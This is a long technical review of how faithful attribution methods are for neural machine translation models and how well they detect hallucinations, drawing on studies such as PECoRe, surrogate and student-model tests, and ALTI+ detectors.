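Suppose context raises the probability of *elle* from 0.25 to 0.65, lowers that of *il* from 0.70 to 0.30, and leaves the remaining 0.05 unchanged. The divergence is 0.65 ln(0.65/0.25) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.37. It is only about 0.002 if context raises a word's probability from 0.88 to 0.90 and the other probabilities fall in proportion. In the tests, the method selected tokens whose divergence was more than one standard deviation above the sentence average.

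Sarti and colleagues evaluated PECoRe on 250 hand-checked SCAT examples and 400 examples from DiscEval-MT, a set of short handwritten texts with ambiguous pronouns and nouns. They used three English-to-French models, trained further to use context, and measured agreement with the human marks by F1. For finding context-sensitive words, the divergence did as well as or better than measures based only on the chosen word's probability. The share of gradient scores that fell on the context did poorly, so a large total score for the context is weak evidence that the context changed a particular word.

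Gradients were the most robust method for finding the context words responsible for each context-sensitive word. Performance dropped the most for attention from a single head, chosen for agreeing best with the annotations, when PECoRe had to find the context-sensitive words itself. Every method's results varied widely between examples.

Some of the disagreements came from the annotations. PECoRe selected the formal *votre* and the informal *toi*, which matched the form of address in earlier sentences, but the SCAT annotators had marked only words that determine gender. In other cases, the model may not have needed the cue that the annotators marked. The larger of two related models produced the right pronoun in 83% of the SCAT examples, including 58% where it needed the context and 25% where it did not. In that 25%, a default to the masculine, for example, could have produced the right answer,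 so a faithful attribution need not point to the noun that a translator would mark.

PECoRe also works without annotations. In one passage from Wikipedia, a mob of market women forces the King and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence begins *In a carriage, they traveled back*. French uses the masculine *ils* for a man and a woman together, but the model wrote the feminine *elles*. PECoRe traced the pronoun to the market women. A translator would have marked the King and Madam Elizabeth, so the attribution would score badly for plausibility, but it is a believable explanation of the mistake. Without the earlier sentence, the model wrote *ils*, which confirms that the context caused the error. PECoRe used gradients to link the error to the market women in particular, and changing only that phrase would test the link.

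## Testing attributions by deletion, substitution and simulation

An attribution is a claim about a translation model, so researchers can test it on the model instead of comparing it with human annotations. If the model relies on *Vertrag* to produce *contract*, as a high score implies, blanking out *Vertrag* should damage the translation. Someone who knows only the high-scoring words should also be able to predict what the model writes next. Researchers have applied both kinds of test to translation, and have also run experiments that change the attention weights directly.

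### Changing the attention weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether a model would still produce the same word if its attention were moved to other source words. Their German-to-English model was a recurrent network with attention, not a Transformer. At each step they altered the attention weights, recorded which word the model now ranked highest, and then continued from the original translation so that the change could not affect later steps. In one example, the model put most of its attention on *verfügbar* when it produced *accessible*. It still produced *accessible* when they set the weight on *verfügbar* to zero and gave *alle* ("all") the largest weight.

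The table shows how often the output word stayed the same. Function words, such as *the* and *of*, made up 68% of the output.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them so that another position has the largest | 33% | 6% |
| Give every position the same weight | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
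| Keep only the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone cannot reliably explain the model's decisions, because a decision should not have two contradictory justifications. They also note that 68% and 21% are lower bounds, since other changes might have preserved more words.

The premise is questionable because, if two source positions each carry enough information for a word, attention to either one can be a correct explanation. The encoder also blends words, so the vector at *alle* may have contained information about *verfügbar*. The figures better support the narrower conclusion that the position with the largest weight usually mattered for content words. For 79% of these words, none of the three changes preserved the output, and for 83%, the most-attended position alone was enough. The largest weight is much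 weaker evidence that a position mattered for function words, and almost none for the end-of-sentence token, because at least one of the changes preserved that token in 94% of cases.

### Blanking out the highest-ranked words

He and colleagues tested several ways of ranking source words. For each sentence, they added up each source word's integrated gradients scores over all the output words, altered the words with the highest totals, and measured how much BLEU fell. They repeated this with words ranked by attention in the last layer or by frequency in the training corpus, with random content words, and with random words of any kind.

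In a Chinese-to-English Transformer, altering five words per sentence chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than altering random words, and by about 1 point more than altering words chosen by attention. Altering content words or frequent words did only slightly more damage than altering random ones. Integrated gradients also outperformed attention and random choice on an older recurrent model, and on English-French and English-Japanese translation in both directions.

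Integrated gradients did best whether He and colleagues masked the words, deleted them or replaced them with others of the same part of speech, so the zero embeddings it shares with the masking test cannot fully explain its success. The method measured importance relative to zero embeddings, and the masking test replaced words with them.

The test is also coarse because it uses only each source word's total score. If a method wrongly moved the high score of *Vertrag* from *contract* to *yesterday*, the total would stay the same, and so would the test result. BLEU also compares the output with a human translation. If masking *Ich* made the model write *treaty* where the human translator had also written *treaty*, BLEU would rise even though *Ich* had clearly influenced the model.

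### Predicting the model's choice from a few words

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the scores by taking the $k$ source words and $k$ prefix words that scored highest for each predicted word. They then trained a second network, a surrogate, to predict the translation model's output from these words alone. With $k=1$, the surrogate might have to predict *contract* from only *Vertrag* and *the*.

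Let $c_t$ be the full context at step $t$, $f(c_t)$ the word the translation model prefers, and $W_\phi^k(c_t)$ the words that attribution method $\phi$ selects. The ideal measure is the error of the best possible surrogate $Q$ with parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{Q}\,\min_{\theta}\;-\mathbb{E}_{c_t}\Bigl[\log Q\bigl(f(c_t)\mid W_\phi^k(c_t);\theta\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Nobody can search every possible surrogate, so Li and colleagues tried three types of network and evaluated them on held-out sentences. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average error. A perplexity of 5 means the surrogate's predictions were about as uncertain as a pick among five equally likely words.

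They also ran a simpler test without a surrogate, masking all but the selected words and having the translation model itself predict the next word. The table gives perplexities for two German-to-English Transformers, one trained on 167,000 sentence pairs and the other on 4.5 million. The surrogate here is the self-attention network.

| Attribution method | Surrogate, small corpus | Masked model, small corpus | Surrogate, large corpus | Masked model, large corpus |
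|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5.5 | 54.3 | 5.4 | 1,118 |
| Saliency | 10.8 | 193.4 | 15.1 | 2,828 |
| Attention weights | 13.9 | 196.9 | 17.0 | 1,862 |
| Input times gradient | 119.5 | 13,400 | 197.4 | 6,678 |

Evaluation with the surrogate put the four methods in the same order on all six datasets, which covered translation from German, Chinese and French into English. The order also held for larger $k$, and when the surrogate predicted words in the model's own translations instead of words that followed a human prefix. Ranking the methods by AER gave the same order on two of the three test sets with human alignments.

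### Inputs the model never saw

The masked model's results show that deletion tests can partly measure how a model handles unusual inputs, which has little to do with the quality of the attribution. The small model's English vocabulary has 8,876 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would give a perplexity of 8,876. With only the words selected by input times gradient, the model's perplexity was 13,400, worse than uniform guessing. It was trained on complete sentences, never on two words surrounded by blanks.

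Strange inputs can also change which method looks better. On the large German corpus, saliency does better than attention when tested with the surrogate but worse when tested with the masked model. Li and colleagues also drew new test sets at random from their smaller Chinese-to-English data. The masked model kept the original ranking of the four methods in only 53% to 75% of the draws, depending on the number of sentences drawn, while the surrogates did so in at least 97%.

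Guide Labs makes this objection to perturbation methods in general. Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks lie outside the data a model learned from, so the change in its output may reflect how it extrapolates rather than what the missing word contributed. The problem varies in severity. Occlusion uses zero embeddings, yet it gave the best results with the surrogate. Blanking out one word in a long sentence seems to disturb the input much less than blanking out all but two. Replacing words with others of the same part of speech avoids blanks but often produces nonsense sentences, which may also be unfamiliar to the model.

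Training a surrogate removes the mismatch, because the surrogate is trained and tested on the same kind of short word lists. But the surrogate is a different model, and it may find patterns that the translation model never used. The attribution method also scores words after the translation model has made its prediction, so the words it selects can reveal that prediction. For example, a method could select *Ich* whenever the model wrote *contract* and *gestern* whenever it wrote *treaty*. A surrogate could learn this code and predict perfectly, even if neither word had any effect on the translation model.

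Real attribution methods are not designed to work this way, but regularity seems to help them. Li and colleagues counted the different combinations of selected words and predicted word in the small German corpus. Occlusion produced 1.62 million, saliency 1.89 million, attention 1.97 million and input times gradient 2.62 million. Ranking the methods by perplexity gives the same order. Li and colleagues suggest that better methods find patterns that recur across sentences. Such patterns are also easier for any surrogate to learn, whether or not they describe the translation model.

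### Passing attributions to a student model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested eight attribution methods by giving their scores to a new translation model. The idea is that an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the explained model will do, and here a neural network takes the place of that person. The experiment has four steps:

1. A trained translation model, the teacher, processes a source sentence together with its human translation. An attribution method produces a map with a score for each pairing of a source token and a target token.
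2. The researchers rescale each column of the map, which belongs to one target token, to run from 0 to 1.
3. An untrained model, the student, learns to translate from 220,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, it also receives the map, which changes the scores in its attention calculation before the softmax.
4. In the test, the student receives a new source sentence and its map, but not the translation, and writes its own. The gain is the difference in BLEU from a student that never received maps.

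They ran this for German, French and Arabic into English. One set of teachers consisted of Marian-MT models, with about 74 million parameters and one model per language pair. The other teacher was mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million. They combined the map $\mathbf{E}'$ with the student's attention scores $\mathbf{A}$ in four ways, namely addition, averaging, replacement of $\mathbf{A}$ by $\mathbf{E}'$, and entry-by-entry multiplication:

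$$\tilde{\mathbf{A}}=\mathbf{A}\odot\mathbf{E}'$$

Multiplication gave the highest scores in almost every case when the maps went into the encoder's self-attention. The table shows the gains over students without maps, which scored about 26 BLEU for German, 27 for French and 41 for Arabic.

| Attribution method | German, Marian-MT | French, Marian-MT | Arabic, Marian-MT | German, mBART | French, mBART | Arabic, mBART |
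|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 20.0 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| Value zeroing | 19.9 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 25.3 | 35.9 | 33.7 |
| Layer gradient times activation | 11.8 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 18.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.6 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.3 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Saliency | 8.0 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
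| Input times gradient | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| GradientSHAP | 3.3 | 6.5 | 7.3 | −1.2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

Layer gradient × activation works like input × gradient, but it uses the vectors from the encoder's last layer instead of the embeddings. DeepLIFT compares each activation in the network with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back to the input.

With the Marian-MT teachers, attention and value zeroing performed best, followed by layer gradient times activation. With mBART, value zeroing came first for all three languages. Attention came second, but its maps were this useful only when the student received them through multiplication. For French, mBART's attention maps raised BLEU by 32.6 points with multiplication and by 3.7 to 4.7 points with the other operations. For German, the other operations lowered BLEU by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Nourbakhsh and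 colleagues trace this to the last source token, which gets high attention for every target word, much like the attention sinks in other translation models.

Where the map is injected matters even more. Injecting Marian-MT maps into cross-attention usually lowered BLEU, even though cross-attention links source and target tokens, as the maps do. The best result there was a gain of 4.7 points, and replacing the student's own scores with attention maps lowered BLEU by 10.1 points for German and 27.1 for Arabic. Encoder self-attention links source tokens to one another and has no positions for target tokens, so it is hard to see how the student could use a map injected there to determine which source word matters for which output word.

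### Leaked answers and ease of imitation

The teacher's maps depend on the translation that the student has to produce. The number of columns reveals its length, and the scores may reveal its word order. For example, *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben* could become *I signed the contract yesterday* or *Yesterday I signed the contract*. If the first column has its highest score at *gestern*, the student can infer that the human translator wrote the second version.

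Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the design an "oracle setting", describe the map as a kind of memory from which the student can reconstruct the target sentence, and treat the BLEU scores only as relative indicators of explanation quality. They also refer to the target sentence to explain why the encoder and cross-attention results differ. The encoder processes everything at once, so it can make information about later target words available from the start. In cross-attention, each column belongs to a fixed word of the human translation, so the columns no longer match the student's output once it differs from that translation.

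As a check, the researchers gave students random maps and nearly diagonal ones. Random maps lowered BLEU by 2.1 to 2.9 points and diagonal maps by 2.9 to 4.2, so the students did not benefit from just any map. But neither control contained information about the particular human translation, so the check can't show whether the teacher's maps faithfully explain the teacher or just leak that translation to the students. A more informative control would use maps from an alignment tool such as GIZA++, which would draw on the source and the human translation but not the teacher. If those maps helped as much as the teacher's, the gains would not be evidence about the teacher.

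In another experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the human translations with the Marian-MT teachers' output. This comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the maps now explain words the teacher generated. Students without maps matched the teacher's output with a BLEU of 54.6 for German, 53.4 for French and 59.5 for Arabic. The best maps raised these scores to 75.4, 83.0 and 82.8. Attention and value zeroing again produced the highest scores, and GradientSHAP the lowest. However, the students still received maps computed from the sentences they had to reproduce, so this experiment has the same leak.

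To find out why some maps helped more than others, the researchers trained another small Transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct a map from a source sentence and its translation. They measured how often it found the three source tokens with the highest scores for each target token. Across the eight attribution methods, this overlap had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 with the students' BLEU scores. The correlation was much weaker (0.27 to 0.56) for how closely the Attributor matched the whole distribution of scores. They concluded that "the student benefits from what it can imitate".

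This gives attention-based methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness, because attention weights come from a Transformer's attention mechanism and the student also receives the map through its attention mechanism. Ease of imitation doesn't fully explain the results, however, since value zeroing led to larger gains even though mBART's attention maps were the easiest for the Attributor to reconstruct. The safest interpretation is that the better maps contain more information about the target sentence in a form that a Transformer can use. It remains unknown whether they also describe the teacher's computation more accurately.

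The other tests support this caution, because attention ranks differently across them. Attention scored below integrated gradients in the masking test and below saliency in the surrogate test, but far above both in the student test. The studies used different models and extracted attention differently. He and colleagues took it from the last layer, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged it over all layers and heads. Still, anyone claiming that one method is "more faithful" than another should always specify the test.

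In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a related problem outside translation. They call it explanatory inversion when an attribution rationalises an output instead of tracing how the input led to it. To test for this, they add a feature that correlates with the model's output after training, so the model can't have learned to rely on it. In an image task, for example, they placed a bright pixel in the corner of every image from one class, and several methods gave the pixel a high score. LIME and SHAP were prone to such errors on synthetic tables, images and texts.

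The inversion score needs careful interpretation because it penalises attributions for changing when the output changes, as faithful attributions often should. But the experiment would be easy to adapt to translation. One could append a meaningless token to the source whenever the model writes *contract*, confirm that the output stays the same, and check whether the token gets a high attribution score.

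### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on what attribution methods can reveal in principle, which experiments on particular models can't establish. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the model's output from a baseline. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its scores for that model are the sums of its scores for the other two.

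Two functions of one variable, compared at a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, illustrate the difficulty. The first rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and keeps rising. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x=1.8$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x=2$. Any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both cases, because both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. The score alone therefore cannot show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, as in the first function, or lower it, as in the second. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features.

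The theorem concerns questions of this kind, about how a model behaves near a given input. Suppose someone answers yes or no using only the attribution scores. For a sufficiently rich class of models, the worst-case result satisfies:

$$\text{true-positive rate}+\text{true-negative rate}\le 1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. Neural networks easily form a rich enough class, since the only requirement is that the function can change shape near the input while the scores stay the same.

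The result depends on these assumptions. It shows that the scores cannot rule out this behaviour, not that trained translation models usually behave this way. The scores still have meaning, because they divide up the difference from the baseline. The theorem does not cover attention weights, ALTI+ or single-word deletion, because none of them is both complete and linear, but this is not evidence that they do better.

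Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, one can replace *Vertrag* with *Brief* and run the model again to see whether the English noun changes. This test requires no attribution, and it avoids unnatural inputs because the new sentence is ordinary German.

### Training a model to handle missing words

Guide Labs, which develops the interpretable model Steerling-8B, argues that explanation has to be part of training. Its August 2026 report sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or internal states. With $\Delta\ell_y$ for the observed change in the raw score of token $y$, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ for the change that the attribution predicts, and $\xi$ for a tolerance, the condition is:

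$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

The second condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for such changes. Most deletion tests on translation models fail this condition because the models were not trained on zero embeddings.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with a special mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. To score an input token, Guide Labs replaces it with the mask and measures how much the raw score of the output token falls. This is an occlusion score with a baseline that the model knows from training, which solves the problem of unfamiliar blanks. But because the mask stands for an unknown word during training, masking *Vertrag* measures the value of knowing which word is there, not the effect of removing it from the sentence. Redundant words also remain a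 problem, since masking one may barely change the score while another still supplies the same information.

Guide Labs reports that the part of the model that routes predictions through named concepts accounts for 4% of its parameters, and estimates that this share would fall below 1% in the largest models. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of training compute, the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow with scale. The company puts Steerling-8B within about 10% of the average benchmark score of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, although the model trails OLMo 2 7B by much more. The company also had to build a library of over 33,000 concepts and label more than a trillion tokens with them, but the input scores require only the masking.

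Guide Labs has a commercial interest in concluding that explanations added after training are inadequate, but the perplexities reported by Li and colleagues independently support its point about unfamiliar inputs. The company also makes the stronger claim that such methods cannot guarantee faithfulness. Even if that is true, they could still be faithful in particular cases.

None of this explains the translation models that people already use. Marian-MT was not trained with Steerling's mask token, so the token would be another unfamiliar input. Developers could train an existing model further on sentences with masked words, but this would change its weights, and the explanations would then describe the new model. If the original model translated *Vertrag* as *treaty* last year, a faithful explanation of that translation has to come from the original weights.

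## What the scores show when a translation is wrong

Researchers can also test attribution scores on wrong translations. Sometimes a model produces a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with the source, which researchers call a hallucination. A common explanation is that the model relied on the target prefix and neglected the source. If so, a method that measures the source's share of each prediction should show a low share when the model hallucinates.

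### Giving the model a wrong beginning

Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation, which divides credit for each prediction between the source sentence and the target prefix, to study how a Transformer responds to a wrong prefix. They gave an English-to-French model three kinds of prefix: the human translation, the model's own translation, and an unrelated French sentence. The source sentence's share was higher with the model's own prefix than with the human one. With an unrelated prefix, it dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long.

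The task resembles translating *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben* when the translation has to begin with *The weather in*. A human translator would also have to rely on the English to continue that sentence, so the drop is partly reasonable given such an unusual task. In addition, the model had not written the unrelated prefixes itself.

Comparing differently trained models on the same test is more informative. In ordinary training a model always sees correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue its own, which may contain mistakes. Voita and colleagues also tested minimum risk training, in which a model generates whole translations and learns to prefer those that resemble the human reference. After an unrelated prefix, this model relied on the source more than any of the others did. Wang and Sennrich had already found in 2020 that such training reduces hallucinations, so here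 a higher source share goes with a lower error rate. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during ordinary training also raised the source share, while doing the same to source tokens lowered it.

Models trained on up to 30 million sentence pairs relied more on the source than a model trained on one million, and they concentrated on fewer source words at a time. During training, the source share first fell, then rose, and after that changed only slightly.

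Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations in a German-to-English model by inserting a token for an unknown word into the prefix. They kept the cases in which the normal translation had a BLEU score of at least 20 and the disturbed one scored at most 3, meaning it shared almost nothing with the human translation. In these cases the source contribution, measured with ALTI+, fell far below its usual level. Two different attribution methods therefore agree, but both experiments interfered with the prefix, and hallucinations in normal use may begin in another way.

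### Translating into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues found a similar drop without interfering. They measured source contributions in M2M, a translation model for 100 languages, for English paired with French, Spanish, Zulu and Xhosa. French and Spanish each have more than 100 million sentence pairs available for training, while Zulu and Xhosa each have fewer than one million. The source contributed much less when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish.

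They hypothesize that a prefix in a language that was rare in the training data may affect the model like a corrupted prefix, making it rely less on the source, and they call for further research. Another possible explanation is that Zulu and Xhosa words, which are often long, split into more tokens. The later pieces of a word depend heavily on the earlier ones, so the source share could fall even in a perfect translation. Comparing good and bad Zulu translations of similar length would help separate the two explanations.

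Giving relevant words more weight during training might help low-resource models that neglect them. In *Relevance-guided Neural Machine Translation*, Tourni and Wijaya (2023) multiplied each token's internal vectors by its relevance score and trained models to predict the translation from the weighted vectors. With 132,000 sentence pairs, the best setting raised BLEU from 5.2 to 5.6 for English to Kazakh and from 8.0 to 8.5 for Kazakh to English. With 22,000 pairs, English to Gujarati rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but Gujarati to English fell from 2.7 to 0.7. The method usually made French translation worse. The Gujarati and Kazakh results are weak evidence that relevance scores can repair a model, because translations with such low scores are mostly unusable.

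### Hallucinations that nobody provoked

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, looked for hallucinations in ordinary text. They trained a German-to-English Transformer, had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentence pairs that they had kept out of training, and used ten detection methods to select 3,415 suspicious translations. Professional translators then labelled them. Even in this selection, 60% were correct and only 294 were hallucinations:

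- 118 were fully detached from the source. For example, a German sentence about opening the windows to enjoy the view became *The staff were very friendly and helpful*.
- 90 were strongly detached but kept some of the content. A complaint about expensive bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there.
- 86 were oscillatory, meaning that they repeated words or phrases, as in *Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia*.

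Nearly all the translations with heavy attention to the end-of-sentence marker were correct, although many researchers had taken this pattern as a sign of hallucination. This fits the earlier finding that models use the marker to ignore the source when the prefix is enough to predict the next token. The best detector of hallucinations was the average log-probability per token, a much simpler measure that a model computes anyway as it translates.

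In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) added up the ALTI+ contributions of all source tokens to each translated token, averaged these sums over the translation, and flagged translations with a low average. They compared this method with log-probability and with four outside models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE and LASER measure how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are, and XNLI scores whether each sentence follows from the other.

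The next table gives two measures in percent. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing gives 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
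|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 20.8 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

Low source contribution detects fully detached hallucinations very well. Catching 90% of them requires checking about 160 translations with ALTI+, compared with about 340 with log-probability. The method works much less well for all hallucinations together. Dale and colleagues count 323 of these among the same 3,415 translations, or 9.5%. Catching 90% of them requires checking about 2,300 translations with ALTI+, compared with 1,100 with LaBSE. The resulting precision for ALTI+ is 12.5%, only slightly better than picking translations at random.

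The detectors miss different errors. Averaging over the whole translation hides a partial hallucination if the other words still depend on the source. The ALTI+ scores of strongly detached translations form two groups, one like full hallucinations and one like ordinary errors, so a low threshold misses the second group. COMET-QE misses almost all full hallucinations but detects oscillatory ones well. A rule based on repeated phrases found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory translations, with no false alarms. XNLI also flags many translations that leave out part of the source, and LASER flags many correct ones.

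These rates do not carry over directly to everyday use. Hallucinations are far rarer in ordinary translations than in the annotated set, so a larger share of the flagged sentences would be false alarms. The set also contains only translations that at least one of the original ten methods had flagged. Nobody has measured how well ALTI+ or LaBSE would detect any kind of hallucination that all ten missed.

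### When the source contribution does not fall

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, altered the source instead of the prefix. They misspelled or randomly capitalised words in English sentences, or inserted a token at the start, and then had a Transformer translate the sentences into Chinese. They collected 2,200 cases in which the change had turned an acceptable translation into an unrelated one. They used the same kind of relevance propagation as Voita and colleagues, but the source share was higher during these hallucinations, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

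This contradicts the idea that a hallucinating model always neglects the source. But if an extra token at the start of the sentence triggers the hallucination, the output depends on the source but not on its meaning. A source share measures how much the output depends on the source words, not whether it reflects their meaning. The relevance method may also have distorted the shares, since later work questions whether it conserves relevance inside attention.

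Xu and colleagues found a better sign in the way contributions change from word to word. In a normal translation, the important source words change as the model writes. In a hallucination they tend to stay the same and often lie near the start of the source. To measure this, Xu and colleagues cut the output into $M$ segments of $k$ tokens, averaged the source contributions in each segment into a vector $\bar{\mathbf{R}}_m$, and compared neighbouring segments:

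$$s_k=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\cos\bigl(\bar{\mathbf{R}}_m,\bar{\mathbf{R}}_{m+1}\bigr)$$

Suppose three source words contribute (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) to one segment and (0.1, 0.1, 0.6) to the next. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.34. If the contributions to the second segment are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) instead, the similarity is almost 1, even though the total source contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

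A classifier with fewer than 400 parameters learned these patterns from about 1,000 artificial examples. Xu and colleagues then tested it on natural translations of European legislation and TED talks, which bilingual annotators had labelled. The table gives AUC in percent:

| Detector | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patterns | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same patterns in attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
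| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| XLM-R, a language model trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Translation probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

Without the measure of change between segments, the classifier's AUC fell to 76.6 and 80.0. It missed some hallucinations that began with long stretches of rare words, and it often flagged translations that were incomprehensible but followed the source word by word.

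Translation probability was the best detector in the study by Guerreiro and colleagues, but here it was no better than guessing for Chinese and worse than guessing for English. Xu and colleagues point out that the probability can be low for a faithful translation with rare words and high for a hallucination made of common words. Both effects matter more in legal text, which differs from the model's training data. Any ranking of detectors therefore needs to include the kind of text they were tested on.

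They also ran a small test on 10,000 news sentences, where hallucinations were rare. Of the 20 translations the classifier ranked as most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations. When they required the classifier and LASER to agree, only nine translations remained, eight of which were hallucinations.

### Language models that copy their examples

A language model prompted to translate often receives example translations along with the source sentence, so a low source contribution can mean that it relied on the examples. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) used ALTI to measure this reliance in Llama-2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and in Tower, a version trained further on multilingual text and translations. Each prompt contained five examples.

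The first example usually contributed most, and in models not trained on translations it did so for more than 95% of the German-to-English prompts. Even when the researchers made the test sentence and its correct translation the last example, the first example contributed most in these models far more often than would happen by chance. Tower relied less on the examples than Llama-2 did.

In one German-to-English case, Tower copied the translation from the first example. The source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that example, so here the scores locate the origin of the wrong text. Low source contribution detected Tower's full hallucinations with an AUC of 97.3 for German to English and 88.7 for English to Russian. For Llama-2 translating English to Russian, the AUC was 52.3, barely better than guessing. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of examples, unlike Llama-2's.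 Another language model, rather than human annotators, labelled the hallucinations, so the figures also depend on its labels.

Newer detectors for language models often use internal states directly. According to *CrossHallu* (2026), researchers have studied these detectors mostly in English, so it is unclear whether a detector trained on one language works on another. For translation into languages such as Zulu, working across languages matters more than scoring well on English text.

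### Showing scores to translators

A score that detects errors could help the people who correct them. In *Exploring NMT Explainability for Translators Using NMT Visualising Tools*, Gonzalez-Saez, Nakhlé and colleagues (2024) asked a focus group of six translators to try several displays on ten English sentences. Each translator's target language was Chinese, Spanish or French.

They preferred the displays that offered alternatives, which were a list of the most probable next tokens and a tree of the candidate translations the model had considered. The French list for *requested* included *demander*, *exiger* and *solliciter*. They found attention weights harder to interpret, though possibly useful for teaching. The attribution heatmaps, computed with input times gradient, seemed of little use for their work.

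For example, in *The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us*, the Chinese model translated *calls* with a word for a public appeal. The heatmap linked the right words even though the translation was wrong, so the translators could not tell whether to trust the heatmap. It may well have been correct, because *calls* probably did lead to the Chinese word. A plain attribution cannot show that the model chose the wrong meaning. A contrastive score, with the correct Chinese word as the foil, is at least designed to show which input words favored the wrong word over the correct one. The study had only six translators and ten sentences, so it is better suited to revealing such problems than to measuring how common they are.

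Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, ran a much larger experiment with 42 professionals. Of these, 24 edited machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, and the others prepared reference edits or judged the results. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, translated by the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. Each editor saw one of four versions:

- no highlights
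- highlights where at least two of three other professionals had made changes
- highlights from XCOMET, a separate model trained on human error annotations
- highlights from the translation model itself

Only the last kind came from the translation model itself. The researchers ran the model ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and highlighted words whose log-probability varied a lot between runs. This variation measures the model's uncertainty about a word but does not attribute that uncertainty to any source word.

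To judge the highlights fairly, the researchers compared them with the changes made by editors who had not seen any. For Italian, highlights based on the model's own uncertainty covered 37% of the characters those editors changed, compared with 35% for XCOMET, a detector trained on human annotations, 55% for highlights based on other professionals' work, and 18% for random highlights. For Dutch, the figures were 31%, 24%, 40% and 19%, in the same order. The model's uncertainty was therefore about as good a guide as XCOMET to what editors would change.

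No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. On medical texts, two-thirds of the editors were slower than they had been on similar texts without highlights, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to a factor of three. Speed varied more between editors than between types of highlight. Highlights also led Italian editors to change more than twice as much text, and Dutch editors about a third less.

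Editing greatly improved the translations in every condition, and highlights made little difference to the overall quality scores. However, editors with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of the 13 critical errors the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Only the model's own highlights marked all the planted errors in both languages. But the researchers wrote these errors by hand, so the model may have been uncertain because it would never have produced those words, and mistakes it makes confidently should be harder to find.

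The editors mostly thought the highlights had not helped. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Even highlights based on other professionals' corrections got little praise, so better error detection alone may not make such tools more useful.

### Detecting an error and explaining it

In most of the comparisons by Dale and colleagues, LaBSE detects hallucinations at least as well as ALTI+, although it uses only the source and the finished translation. A high detection rate therefore shows that a score contains information about errors, but the same information may be available without examining the model's internals.

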